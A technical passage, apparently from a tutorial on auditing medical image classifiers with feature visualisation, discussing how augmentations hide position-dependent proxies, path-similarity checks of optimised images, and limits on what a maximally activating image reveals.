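This is a moving average of c, which blurs it. In the second case, shifting the input doesn't change the network's output, so f(Sₐx) = f(x) for every image. The gradient then shifts with the image, so g(Sₐx) = Sₐg(x). After shifting back, every term in the sum equals g(x), so the average is the original gradient, unblurred.

The strength of the blur in the first case depends on how fine the pattern is. Take a gradient along one row that repeats every P pixels, cⱼ = cos(2πj/P), and shifts of −1, 0 and 1. Averaging each value with its two neighbours gives

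c̄ⱼ = cⱼ · (1 + 2 cos(2π/P)) / 3

For a pattern of period 2, which alternates from one pixel to the next, cos(π) = −1 and the factor is −1/3. The pattern keeps a third of its amplitude, with its high and low values swapped. For a period of 16, the factor is 0.95. Averaging therefore greatly weakens the checkerboard from strided convolutions and leaves broad shapes almost unchanged. In the earlier example of a strided filter, the gradient along the row was 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. After averaging, its five middle values are 1.33, 1.33, 1.67, 1.33 and 1.33.

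Wider shifts affect coarser patterns too. The last column below uses all 33 whole-pixel shifts from −16 to 16.

| Period of the gradient pattern | Amplitude left, shifts up to 1 pixel | Amplitude left, shifts up to 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 33% (reversed) | 3% |
| 4 pixels | 33% | 3% |
| 16 pixels | 95% | 3% |
| 64 pixels | 100% | 62% |
| 224 pixels | 100% | 96% |

Real networks fall between the two cases. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) calls a function invariant to shifts if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged, and equivariant if the output shifts with the input. Convolution and pooling are equivariant when they move one pixel at a time, except at the edges of the image, but most current networks also skip positions. If a filter's output along a row is 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4 and the next layer keeps every second value, starting with the first, the average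 of the kept values is 0, but it becomes 4 if the image shifts by one pixel. *Translation Insensitive CNNs* (2019) derives the general form of this difference and attributes it to the abrupt filters that networks learn, rather than to skipping alone. Smoother filters would reduce the difference, and they would need to be smoother still for larger skips.

The derivation applies to real proxies that depend on position as well as to artefacts of the sampling grid, which is a problem for an audit. Suppose a classifier responds to brightness in the top left corner of the frame because one hospital puts its metal token there. This part of the gradient stays fixed to the frame when the image moves, just as the checkerboard does, so random shifts blur both.

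### Settings in published work

In *Feature Visualization*, every step of the optimisation applied the same sequence:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels on each side, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop away the padding.

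Lucid, the code library that accompanies the article, also works with other settings, for example much smaller shifts (one pixel), the same rotations (up to 5 degrees) and stronger rescaling (up to about 10%).

Later researchers have often kept close to this recipe. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualised concepts inside a network using the default augmentations of Lucent, which reimplements Lucid for another programming framework. *SALVE* (2025) padded the image with 16 pixels of mid-grey, shifted it by 8 pixels, rescaled and rotated it at random, and cropped the centre back to 224 × 224 pixels. These defaults suit photographs of animals and objects, whose labels seldom depend on the subject's position in the frame or the camera's tilt. X-rays are different because radiographers position patients in a standard way and put markers in standard places.

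*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) is a rare example of fitting the settings to the target. The study visualised units at the centre of layers at various depths, and large shifts often left the unit with a low activation after optimisation. The researchers therefore used no shifts for the earliest layers they examined, shifts of 4 pixels for the next ones and the default of 16 only for deeper layers, accepting less interpretable images in return for more accurate activations. Large shifts probably lower the activation because a unit in an early layer covers only a small patch of the image, and a shift of 16 pixels can move the pattern out of that patch. They cause the same problem for a proxy at a fixed position, even when the target is the final margin.

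Deeper networks tend to need more and larger transformations, which Fel and colleagues describe as common knowledge among practitioners. They add that for some modern architectures, no number of transformations is enough with the Fourier parameterisation. An auditor of a recent model may face pressure to increase the augmentations until the image becomes readable, but each increase hides more proxies from the audit.

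### The search for prototype settings

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, chose their augmentations by a systematic search. A prototype, in their sense, is an image optimised for a class logit that also produces internal activations like those of real images of the class. Their method starts from random pixels and has two stages. It first minimises a "probability variance loss", which makes every class about equally likely, so that the starting image favours none of them. It then minimises the sum of two losses:

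L = L_c + L_hf

L_c is the negative of the class logit, so lowering it raises the logit. L_hf penalises large differences between adjacent pixels, much as total variation does. The procedure uses Adam to optimise the pixels directly for 512 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, with random rescaling, rotation and translation.

To set the augmentations, Tagade and Rumbelow tried five ranges for each of the three transformations, or 125 combinations in all. Rescaling ran from none to factors between 0.5 and 1.5, rotation from none to 180 degrees in either direction, and translation from none to half the width and height of the image. They generated goldfish prototypes from a ResNet18 and scored each combination by path similarity, here the rank correlation between the prototype's activations and the average activations of 100 real goldfish images, averaged over all layers. These were the five best:

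| Scale | Rotation | Translation | Path similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 180° | 0.5 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 30° | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 30° | 0.5 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 60° | 0.1 | 0.561 |
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 30° | 0.5 | 0.560 |

Tagade and Rumbelow adopted the first row for all their other prototypes, including those from which they drew conclusions about skin colour and academic gowns. But the search gives little reason to prefer it to the other four. The five scores differ by at most 0.004, and they are given without error margins. For prototypes of 11 other classes made with the chosen settings, Tagade and Rumbelow report a spread of 0.06, 15 times as large. The five rows include rotations from 30 to 180 degrees and translations from a tenth to half of the image, so the score hardly distinguishes between settings that could affect a proxy very differently.

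The choice of class also matters. A goldfish looks much the same wherever it appears in the frame and is often photographed at odd angles, so a classifier has little reason to use its position or orientation. The winning settings would be drastic for a chest X-ray. If a marker is 10 pixels from the top and left edges of a 224 × 224 image, translation by up to half the image in each direction leaves it inside the frame in about 30% of steps. Rotation about the centre by a random angle, with no translation, leaves it inside the frame about 13% of the time, whereas a mark at the centre stays in view under either transformation.

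The search also doesn't show whether augmentation explains the quality of the prototypes. Tagade and Rumbelow found that their images produced activations closer to those of real images than Lucent's did, but their method also differs from Lucent's in its parameterisation, starting image and penalty. An auditor of a medical classifier could repeat the search on X-rays, but path similarity would still be the wrong score to maximise by itself. Settings that erase a small corner marker may leave the activations just as close to those of an average X-ray.

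### What MACO's augmentations cost

MACO, the method that fixes the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients, needs only two augmentations. At each step, Fel and colleagues add uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to every pixel, then take a random crop and enlarge it to the full input size. They draw the fraction of the image that the crop covers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They optimise for 256 steps using NAdam, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 1.0.

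They then removed the method's components one after another to measure what each contributes. The network was FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts patches of different sizes. Two of the measures assess how natural the images are, and lower is better for both. FID compares the whole set of optimised images with real photographs, while the plausibility score measures how far an optimised image lies from real images of its class inside the network. Each row below also lacks the components removed in the rows above it.

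| Version | FID | Plausibility score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 211.0 | 571.7 | 5.12 |
| Without transparency | 208.1 | 617.9 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 299.2 | 680.1 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 324.5 | 707.3 | 11.7 |

Removing both augmentations more than doubled the logit and made the images less natural on both measures. The same happened with the older Fourier method, where removing the augmentations raised the logit from 3.22 to 12.4 and the FID from 259.0 to 312.5.

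A higher logit is expected without augmentation, because the image has to score highly in only one exact version, and the average of f over many versions can't exceed the highest value f takes for any image. The ablation doesn't show where the extra 6.6 units of logit come from. Most may come from noise of the kind that produced the "bell pepper" image, but some may come from real features that work only at a particular position or scale, which could include a proxy. FID and plausibility can't separate the two, since they measure resemblance to real images rather than what the network relies on.

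An auditor should therefore not compare runs by their logits, because an image made without augmentation will usually score higher than one made with it, whether or not the classifier uses a proxy.

### Which proxies each augmentation suppresses

An augmentation suppresses a feature when the transformation weakens the classifier's response to it. Developers commonly apply random augmentations during training so that the network learns to ignore the changes, which makes the classifier's training a good guide to which augmentations an audit can safely use. Fel and colleagues found faint "phantom" objects in the images from one vision transformer. They took these as a sign that the network was insensitive to hue, which they attributed to the colour changes typical in training such models. If a developer trained the pneumothorax model with rotations of up to 5 degrees, rotations of that size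 in the audit should conceal little. Rotations of 180 degrees could conceal more, because they go well beyond what the network learned to ignore.

*Rotation and mirroring* suppress cues that depend on orientation. One such cue is the text of a hospital's label, if the classifier responds to the strokes of the letters only when they are upright. Another is the surface of fluid in a chest that also contains air, which is flat and horizontal if the patient was upright but not if the patient was lying down. The surface therefore indicates posture, which can be a proxy because very ill patients are often X-rayed in bed. It is also a real sign of disease, so a search with large rotations may miss both the proxy and the sign. Mirroring, which some earlier methods included, makes it harder to see whether the classifier distinguishes left from right, so it would be a poor choice when laterality markers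 are suspected proxies.

*Translation and cropping* suppress marks that matter only at a fixed position, and cropping has a particularly strong effect. If MACO's crops fell with equal probability anywhere inside the image, and each covered a quarter of its area, a marker 10 pixels from two edges of a 224 × 224 image would appear in about 1% of them, at twice its normal size and in a different part of the frame. Cues that work anywhere are suppressed less. If the classifier responds to the letter L wherever it occurs, the search can draw the letter near the middle, or draw several copies so that at least one is usually in view. The location of a feature in an augmented image is therefore weak evidence of where it matters in a real X-ray.

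Ghiasi and colleagues go further in this direction. They first optimise a small patch at the centre, then enlarge the image in seven stages of 400 steps, adding a border of random noise each time. They found that without this procedure, recognisable content tends to scatter towards the edges. The procedure works well for their aim of producing a coherent picture of an object, but in an audit it would make the search less likely to use the edges, where technicians place tokens and letters.

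*Noise and blur* suppress fine texture, such as the grain of a particular scanner. Noise hides a texture fainter than the noise, unless the network combines the texture over a large area. The search can sometimes compensate by strengthening the texture, but MACO's limit on magnitudes restricts this. Blur removes the texture before it reaches the network. Rotation and rescaling also blur slightly because they interpolate between pixels. In an alternating pattern, the interpolated value halfway between two pixels is zero. Whole-pixel shifts need no interpolation, so they preserve grain to the extent that the network responds equally to shifted grain. They still weaken patterns tied to the sampling grid. An auditor who suspects a scanner proxy should therefore prefer whole-pixel shifts to blurring.

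*Colour changes* suppress cues from staining and ink. Ghiasi and colleagues introduced an augmentation called ColorShift:

ColorShift(x) = σx − μ

At every step, ColorShift draws a new random factor σ between about 0.37 and 2.72 and a new random amount μ between −1 and 1 for each colour channel. It improved the images more than mirroring, resized crops, milder colour changes or random conversion to grey, and it made a total variation penalty unnecessary. The paper conjectures that unnatural colours force the search to find meaningful shapes, because realistic colours alone no longer produce a high score.

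The full method combines ColorShift with shifts and the growing patch. On one vision transformer, other classifiers recognised the intended class in 77.0% of this method's images, compared with 35.2% for an older penalty-based method. On a different type of network, the two methods performed about the same (49.2% and 51.3%).

For a skin classifier, this strength is a drawback. The proxy in the certified melanoma classifier was gentian violet, an ink of a specific colour. If a classifier responds only to a narrow range of violet, ColorShift moves the ink out of that range at most steps, so drawing the ink does little to raise the average score. If the melanoma logit instead rose in proportion to the amount of blue, adding blue would still raise the average score under ColorShift. An auditor cannot know in advance which kind of response the classifier has, so at least one run needs to leave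 the colours unchanged. On grey X-rays, ColorShift changes only brightness and contrast, which may conceal differences in exposure between hospitals.

### Switching augmentations off to find a corner marker

The auditor can check what the augmentations conceal by repeating the search with each one switched off in turn, keeping the other settings, the number of steps and the random starting image the same. This comparison should be repeated from several starting images, because two runs with identical settings can produce different pictures. If a shape appears every time one augmentation is off and never when it is on, it may be a proxy that depends on the property that augmentation changes (position, orientation, texture or colour).

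This test needs some care, as the example of a corner marker illustrates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a metal token usually sits 10 pixels from the top and left edges of a 224 × 224 image, and that the pneumothorax margin rises by 3 when the token is within 4 pixels of that place both horizontally and vertically. Suppose also that drawing the token adds 1 to the prior's penalty. The token is then worth drawing only if its average gain is above 1, so it must land within that range in more than a third of steps.

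With random shifts of up to 16 pixels, 9 of the 33 possible shifts along each axis keep the token close enough. The chance that the horizontal and vertical shifts both do so is (9/33)², or 7.4%, so the average gain is 0.22 and the best image has no token. Covering the corner with copies would raise the chance of a match, but each copy would add to the penalty.

Switching off the shifts is not enough to reveal the token, because rotation and rescaling act around the centre of the image and so move the corners most. A rotation of 5 degrees moves this token by about 13 pixels, and enlargement by 5% moves it by about 7. *Feature Visualization* uses 11 rotations and 5 scale factors, and only 7 of the 55 combinations keep the token within range.

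| Augmentations in use | Chance that the token is in place | Average gain | Does the token appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts up to 16 pixels only | 7% | 0.22 | No |
| Rotation and rescaling, no shifts | 13% | 0.38 | No |
| Rotation only | 45% | 1.36 | Yes |
| Rescaling only | 60% | 1.80 | Yes |
| Shifts up to 4 pixels only | 100% | 3.00 | Yes |
| None of the three | 100% | 3.00 | Yes, possibly under noise |

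Since several augmentations can each hide the same marker, the auditor should also run the search with shifts, rotation, rescaling and cropping all switched off. A mark at a fixed position is most likely to appear in this run. The run also has the least protection against the checkerboard, so the auditor should keep the Fourier or multi-resolution parameterisation on. Shifts of up to 4 pixels are a useful compromise. In this example they do not weaken the token, and they reduce a gradient pattern of period 2 to 11% of its amplitude.

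Comparing the runs also helps show how the classifier uses the marker. If the token appears in the corner only when the position-changing augmentations are off, the response probably depends on position. If tokens also appear elsewhere under the full set of augmentations, the classifier probably responds to small bright objects in general. If no run shows a token, the classifier may ignore it, but the penalty may also be too high, or a stronger feature may dominate the image. In the example, a token that raised the margin by only 0.8 would not appear at any setting in the table, because drawing it would always add more to the penalty than to the margin. Lowering the penalty in the corners, or removing it for one run, would test whether the penalty is suppressing the token.

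## Checking that the network treats the image like a real one

An optimised image may produce a high margin through different units than a patient's X-ray does. A real X-ray might raise the pneumothorax margin by activating units for edges, then for a lung border, then for the dark gap outside it. The optimised image could reach the same margin through units that real X-rays barely activate. If so, a tube in that image would be poor evidence of how the classifier handles tubes in patients.

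In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues devised a test for this problem. It compares the activations caused by an optimised image with those caused by real images of the same class, layer by layer, and the degree of agreement is the image's *path similarity*. The team had rigged some networks to process optimised images and photographs by separate routes, and wanted to know whether ordinary networks do something similar.

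### From activations to a score

The check has four steps:

1. Optimise an image for a class logit. Collect real images of that class and of other classes, and drop any that the network misclassifies.
2. Pass every image through the network and record the activations at each layer.
3. At each layer, compute the Spearman correlation between the activations for two images. Do this for pairs of real images from the same class, for pairs of real images from different classes, and for pairs that combine an optimised image with a real image of its class. Average the results for each type of pair.
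4. Rescale the average for the optimised images so that 0 is the similarity between real images of different classes and 1 is the similarity between real images of the same class.

A Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of raw values. Suppose five units have activations of 0.1, 2.0, 0.5, 6.0 and 1.2 for a real image, and 0.3, 9.0, 4.0, 7.0 and 1.0 for an optimised one. Their ranks from lowest to highest are 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 and 1, 5, 3, 4, 2. If d is the difference between a unit's two ranks and n is the number of units, then without ties

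r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and opposite rankings give −1. Ranks are a sensible choice because optimised images usually cause much larger activations than real ones, and a rank correlation ignores that difference in overall size.

The rescaling in the fourth step is

s = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

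where r_opt, r_diff and r_same are the average correlations for the optimised images, for real images of different classes and for real images of the same class. It is necessary because raw correlations are hard to interpret. If any two photographs correlate at 0.6 in some layer, an optimised image that also reaches 0.6 there has nothing in particular in common with its class.

### Standard visualisations in Inception-V1

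Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier, using images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They chose class logits because nobody disputes what a class logit should respond to, while the role of an internal unit is uncertain. The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 activations. They estimated that comparing every pair of images would take about 1,800 years, so they picked 10 classes at random, made 10 visualisations for each, and computed only a fraction of the correlations.

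The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that the visualisations resembled real images of their own class about as little as images of other classes did. The score rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, two other measures of agreement, gave the same result.

A low score in the earliest layers alone would not matter much, because an optimised cat can differ from a real one in colour and fine edges and still show which features the classifier responds to. However, the mismatch continued well into the middle of the network, where a faithful picture of a cat should activate many of the same units as a photograph. The rise in the last layers is weak reassurance, because the search maximised a logit that those layers compute. Geirhos and colleagues note that agreement there doesn't prove that the activations were produced by the same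 processing.

To test whether the visualisations scored badly only because they were unfamiliar, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two reference levels with photographs from other collections. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same classes, on which standard classifiers are roughly 10 to 15% less accurate. NINCO contains only photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still agreed with each other more than the visualisations agreed with ImageNet photographs of their class, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, although the visualisations may be much stranger than anything in NINCO.

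*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the comparison with Pearson correlations between pairs of images and also found that conventional visualisations follow a different path from real images. The finding seems solid for the standard method, but it does not imply that every optimised image must do the same.

### The reply from Tagade and Rumbelow

Tagade and Rumbelow set out to make images that pass. Their reply dates from 2023, when Geirhos and colleagues had released their work as a preprint. They generated prototypes for 11 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using the settings from their search on goldfish. For each class they averaged the activations of 100 real images, then correlated this average with the activations of the prototype, of the individual real images and of 100 images from other classes. These are the mean Spearman correlations over all layers:

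| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Real images of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real images of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

For ResNet-18, the conversion to the scale from 0 to 1 is

s = (0.54 − 0.41) / (0.50 − 0.41) = 0.13 / 0.09 ≈ 1.4

The same calculation gives 1.6 for InceptionV1. By this measure, the prototypes were closer to the average of their class than real images were. The precise values mean little because the denominator is so small. From rounding alone, the ResNet-18 value could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.6.

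Tagade and Rumbelow proposed a stricter standard, under which a prototype should be closer to the average than real images are in every layer. Prototypes were closer in 38 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 layers of InceptionV1. They also added up the absolute differences between activations, which takes into account size as well as rank. By this measure, prototypes were closer in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of InceptionV1.

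The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Tagade and Rumbelow also scored images from Lucent, which implements the standard method, and got 0.33 for a mosquito net, 0.22 for an Alaskan malamute and 0.31 for a flute. Their own prototypes of the same classes scored 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54. With the ResNet-18 averages as reference levels, the Lucent images fall between −0.9 and −2.1 on the rescaled measure, below even the images of other classes. Both teams therefore found that standard visualisations fail, but Tagade and Rumbelow also showed that this failure is avoidable.

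### How much the reply establishes

The first weakness of the reply is that Tagade and Rumbelow selected their augmentations by path similarity and then reported path similarity as the result. They tuned on goldfish, which was not one of the 11 test classes, and on ResNet-18, not InceptionV1, so this is not simple overfitting. But settings chosen for high path similarity will tend to produce it, whether or not they make the image more faithful in other respects. The comparison with Lucent is also uneven, because Lucent's augmentations were not selected through the same search.

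Comparing activations with an average is another reason for caution. The activations for a real image can be treated as a pattern typical of its class plus details peculiar to that image, such as those from an odd background. Averaging 100 images reduces independent details to about a tenth of their size and leaves the typical pattern. An image with only typical features will then match the average better than a real photograph, whose own details lower its correlation. A score above 1 may therefore mean only that the prototype has fewer peculiarities than a photograph.

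Comparing images in pairs would not remove this preference. For Pearson correlations between images whose activations have equal variance, replacing the pairs with an average multiplies all three raw figures by nearly the same factor, and rescaling cancels that factor. Spearman correlations should behave similarly, though not exactly. *Feature Accentuation* compared pairs and still found that some of its synthetic images were closer to real images than the real images were to each other, which fits this reasoning.

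A preference for typical images can mislead a search for proxies. In the ChestX-ray14 test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. Averaging the activations of all the positive cases would therefore favour images with a drain, whether or not the pneumothorax output depends on one. VITAL's reference images can have the same effect. A proxy present in only 5% of the positive cases would barely change the average, so an image that displayed it prominently might be less similar to the average, even if the classifier depended heavily on the proxy in those cases.

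Tagade and Rumbelow's method, which they describe as data-independent, needs no images to generate a prototype once the settings are fixed. But they fixed the settings using 100 real images of goldfish, and the check itself requires real images of every class it covers. An auditor who has only the weights of a medical classifier could use the goldfish settings but could not check the resulting images.

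X-rays make the small denominator a bigger problem. In ResNet-18 and InceptionV1, the raw correlations for prototypes, same-class images and other images were close together through most of the network and separated only near the end. Chest X-rays all show the same anatomy in nearly the same position, so the correlations for X-rays with and without a pneumothorax may be even closer. If r_diff is 0.80 and r_same is 0.82 at some layer, an optimised image at 0.78 would score −1 and one at 0.84 would score 2, although their raw correlations differ by only 0.06. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the two reference levels differed by less than 0.01. An auditor should do the same and publish the raw correlations next to the rescaled ones.

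### Why passing is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient, so an image that fails it is suspect, but one that passes isn't necessarily trustworthy. They also prove that the image producing the strongest response may reveal very little about the responses to other images, a limit that applies even when the network processes that image normally.

The check is also insensitive to small, important differences, because it gives every unit in a layer equal weight. Take a layer with 1,000 units, of which 10 respond to drains. Suppose two X-rays are identical except that one contains a drain, which moves those 10 units from the middle of the ranking to the top. The sum of the squared rank differences is about 2.5 million, so

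r = 1 − (6 × 2,500,000) / (1000 × 999,999) ≈ 0.985

This measure barely distinguishes the two X-rays, although those 10 units could determine the diagnosis. Both X-rays could pass the check, and the scores would not show whether the classifier relies on drains.

Position adds to the difficulty because the recorded activations of a convolutional layer include a separate value for each channel at each position. Inception-V1's largest layer, for example, has 802,816 values, from 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions. A drain drawn on the left of the image will therefore match a drain on the right poorly in the early layers, even if the classifier treats the two sides alike. Conversely, adding or removing a token 10 pixels square will have little effect on the correlation, because the token covers only 0.2% of a 224 × 224 image.

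### Plausibility, FID and transferability

Fel and colleagues used three other scores to evaluate MACO, the method that fixes the strength of every wave in the image. Each score measures how realistic the images are to some network, but uses a different comparison.

The *plausibility score* is the distance between an optimised image and its nearest real neighbours from the same class, measured using activations in intermediate layers of the network under study. Path similarity measures resemblance to the class as a whole, but an image can get a good plausibility score by resembling a few unusual real images. The plausibility score is therefore less likely to penalise an image that shows a rare proxy, provided that some of the real images contain it.

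*FID*, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a whole set of optimised images with a set of real ones. A separate network, Inception v3, converts each image into a list of numbers. The calculation then finds the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these lists for each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single number per image, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the optimised images have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 9 + 1 = 10. Because the numbers come from Inception v3, FID measures how closely the optimised images resemble real ones in that network, and doesn't test whether the audited classifier processes them normally.

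The *transferability score* is the share of optimised images that other classifiers assign to the intended class. Fel and colleagues used six other classifiers, including MobileNet and VGG16. They computed all three scores for 500 images, each optimised for a different ImageNet class. The table compares MACO with the older Fourier method on two vision transformers (FlexiViT and ViT) and a convolutional network (ResNetV2). The last column shows results averaged over the six classifiers.

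| Network | Method | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Transferability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1473 | 230.7 | 81% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1815 | 250.3 | 40% |
| ViT | MACO | 1097 | 241.7 | 64% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1817 | 257.8 | 40% |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1248 | 312.7 | 91% |
| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1837 | 318.2 | 38% |

MACO does better throughout, but the absolute values are meaningful only within one experiment. In the FlexiViT ablation study, MACO's plausibility score was 571.7 instead of 1473.

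In an audit, how well an image transfers to other models does not show whether the feature in it is a proxy. If the pneumothorax model relies on a hospital's metal token and six models from other hospitals do not, an image dominated by the token would transfer badly because it exposes a fault specific to the audited model. If all seven models had learned from the same archive, they might share the fault, and the image would transfer well.

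Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. An image that departs from the spectrum of natural images to show a spurious feature, such as scanner grain, may score worse on their measures, so an auditor who kept only the most plausible images could discard the one that revealed the proxy. FID is impractical for a two-class medical model because it needs many optimised images per class and a feature network suited to X-rays.

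### Vision transformers

Geirhos and colleagues, and Tagade and Rumbelow, ran their experiments on convolutional networks from 2014 and 2015. The Spearman check needs no new mathematics for a vision transformer, which also produces activations at every layer, with one list of numbers for each image patch. But nobody appears to have published a repeat of the check on a vision transformer in 2025 or 2026.

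Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, optimised images for three convolutional networks and for ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer. They found the transformer's images more abstract and diffuse, and attributed this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image. But they judged the images by eye and did not compare activations, so the images could equally be vague because the search failed to find one that the transformer processes normally.

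The closest recent evidence comes from Görgün and colleagues, who tested whether the network assigned each optimised image to the intended class. This test is much weaker than requiring path similarity, because it checks only the network's output.

| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% |

The figures for the Fourier method and MACO are low even though both methods maximise the logit of the intended class. Görgün and colleagues found that the images contained irrelevant features that led the network to predict unrelated classes. VITAL succeeds partly because it optimises images to match the activations of real ones. Its figures are therefore not an independent check, though they show that such images are possible for vision transformers.

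The same study plotted real and optimised images of five dog breeds according to their activations in the penultimate layer. Images from the Fourier-based methods clustered at a single point far from every real photograph, while VITAL's fell in the middle of the correct breeds. Images from DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics, also fell among the correct breeds, but people could hardly recognise a dog in them. Realistic activations therefore do not guarantee an image that an auditor can interpret.

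### What to do with an image that fails

Suppose an optimised image for pneumothorax contains tubing but has a low path similarity. The auditor should keep the image, because the network does respond to it and the tubing may be a genuine lead. But the auditor should not report it as proof of a proxy, because the low similarity means that tubes in patients' X-rays cannot be assumed to have the same effect. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualisations for exploration, not confirmation, and always alongside real examples.

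The auditor's next step depends on the layer at which the image fails the check. A mismatch confined to the early layers may reflect unusual contrast or texture, and is fairly harmless unless the suspected proxy is itself a texture. A mismatch through the middle layers is more serious, and the auditor should then repeat the search from other starting images and with another parameterisation. Ideally, this would include a run on plain pixels with a penalty on sharp differences, because Tagade and Rumbelow blame the Fourier parameterisation for the poor scores of Lucent's images.

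Another option is to start from a real X-ray, x₀, instead of random noise. *Feature Accentuation* does this with the objective

x∗ = argmax E[ f(t(x)) − λ‖a(t(x)) − a(t(x₀))‖ ]

where a is the list of activations at a chosen layer and the same random transformation t applies to both images. The penalty keeps the internal response close to the response to the original. When λ is 0, the result drifts towards an ordinary visualisation, and when λ is very large, almost nothing changes. At intermediate values, the edited images had high path similarity, though this is unsurprising given that they began as real images and the objective penalised departures from the original activations.

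These edits can also mislead. When the researchers edited a photograph of an iguana to raise the logits that the photograph suppressed most, including "school bus", the image changed substantially. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the original. Similarly, the procedure could add a tube to an X-ray of a healthy chest even if the classifier had found no trace of tubing there.

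The auditor should fix the augmentation settings in advance rather than adjust them until an image passes, run the check on X-rays not used to choose those settings, and report every run. If tubing appears only in images that fail, the auditor should treat the classifier's reliance on tubing as a suspicion to test on real X-rays. If no image passes, the visualisations cannot be used to describe how the classifier normally processes an X-ray, and the rest of the audit has to rely on tests with real ones.

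## What the strongest image leaves out

An optimised image shows the classifier's behaviour at a single point, where the pneumothorax margin is highest. It doesn't show how much each visible feature contributes to the margin, and it may leave out other features that the classifier uses. An image with high path similarity has the same two problems.

### Two models with the same strongest image

Let d be the visibility of a drain in an X-ray and l the visibility of the edge of a collapsed lung, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Consider two models:

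Model A: f(d, l) = 0.9d + 0.1l

Model B: f(d, l) = 0.1d + 0.9l

Both models reach their maximum of 1 when the drain and the lung edge are fully visible, and their minimum of 0 when neither is visible. Feature visualisation would therefore produce the same two pictures for both, even though the models behave very differently on patients.

| X-ray | d | l | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
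| Lung edge and drain | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lung edge, no drain | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Drain, no lung edge | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Model A would miss the untreated patients, but a test on the matched archive could not distinguish it from Model B, because d and l are always equal there.

The search path contains some information that the final image lacks. Starting from d = l = 0, gradient ascent raises d nine times as fast as l in Model A, so a run that stopped early would show mainly a drain. A penalty can also make the image reflect the weights. If the objective is f − ½(d² + l²), the best image for Model A has d = 0.9 and l = 0.1, and the best image for Model B has the reverse. Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation might make simple weighted sums like these recoverable. But a real penalty applies to pixels, so a feature that matters a great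 deal to the classifier may look faint because it takes many pixels to draw.

### What the extremes can determine

Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this ambiguity. They assume that the user of feature visualisation knows four things about a function f: the input with the lowest score, the input with the highest score, and the two scores, f_min and f_max. A *decoder* is any rule, whether a formula or an auditor's judgement, that uses these four items to predict f(x) for every other input x. The proofs assume that the search has found the true extremes, which gradient ascent does not guarantee.

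One decoder simply predicts the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every input. Since no score lies outside the range, its error is never more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

This is Proposition 1 of the paper, and the prediction does not use the pictures. According to Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder and every function f in several broad classes, the same class contains a function f′ that has the same extreme inputs and scores as f, but on which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range at some input.

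Two functions prove this. Suppose the score depends only on the drain's visibility, d, and rises from 0 at d = 0 to 1 at d = 1. One function stays at 0 until d = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The other rises in a straight line to 1 at d = 0.5 and stays there. A half-visible drain scores 0 with the first function and 1 with the second. The decoder receives the same information in both cases, so it makes the same prediction, which must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. With Models A and B, an X-ray that shows a drain and no lung edge scores 0.9 with one model and 0.1 with the other, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

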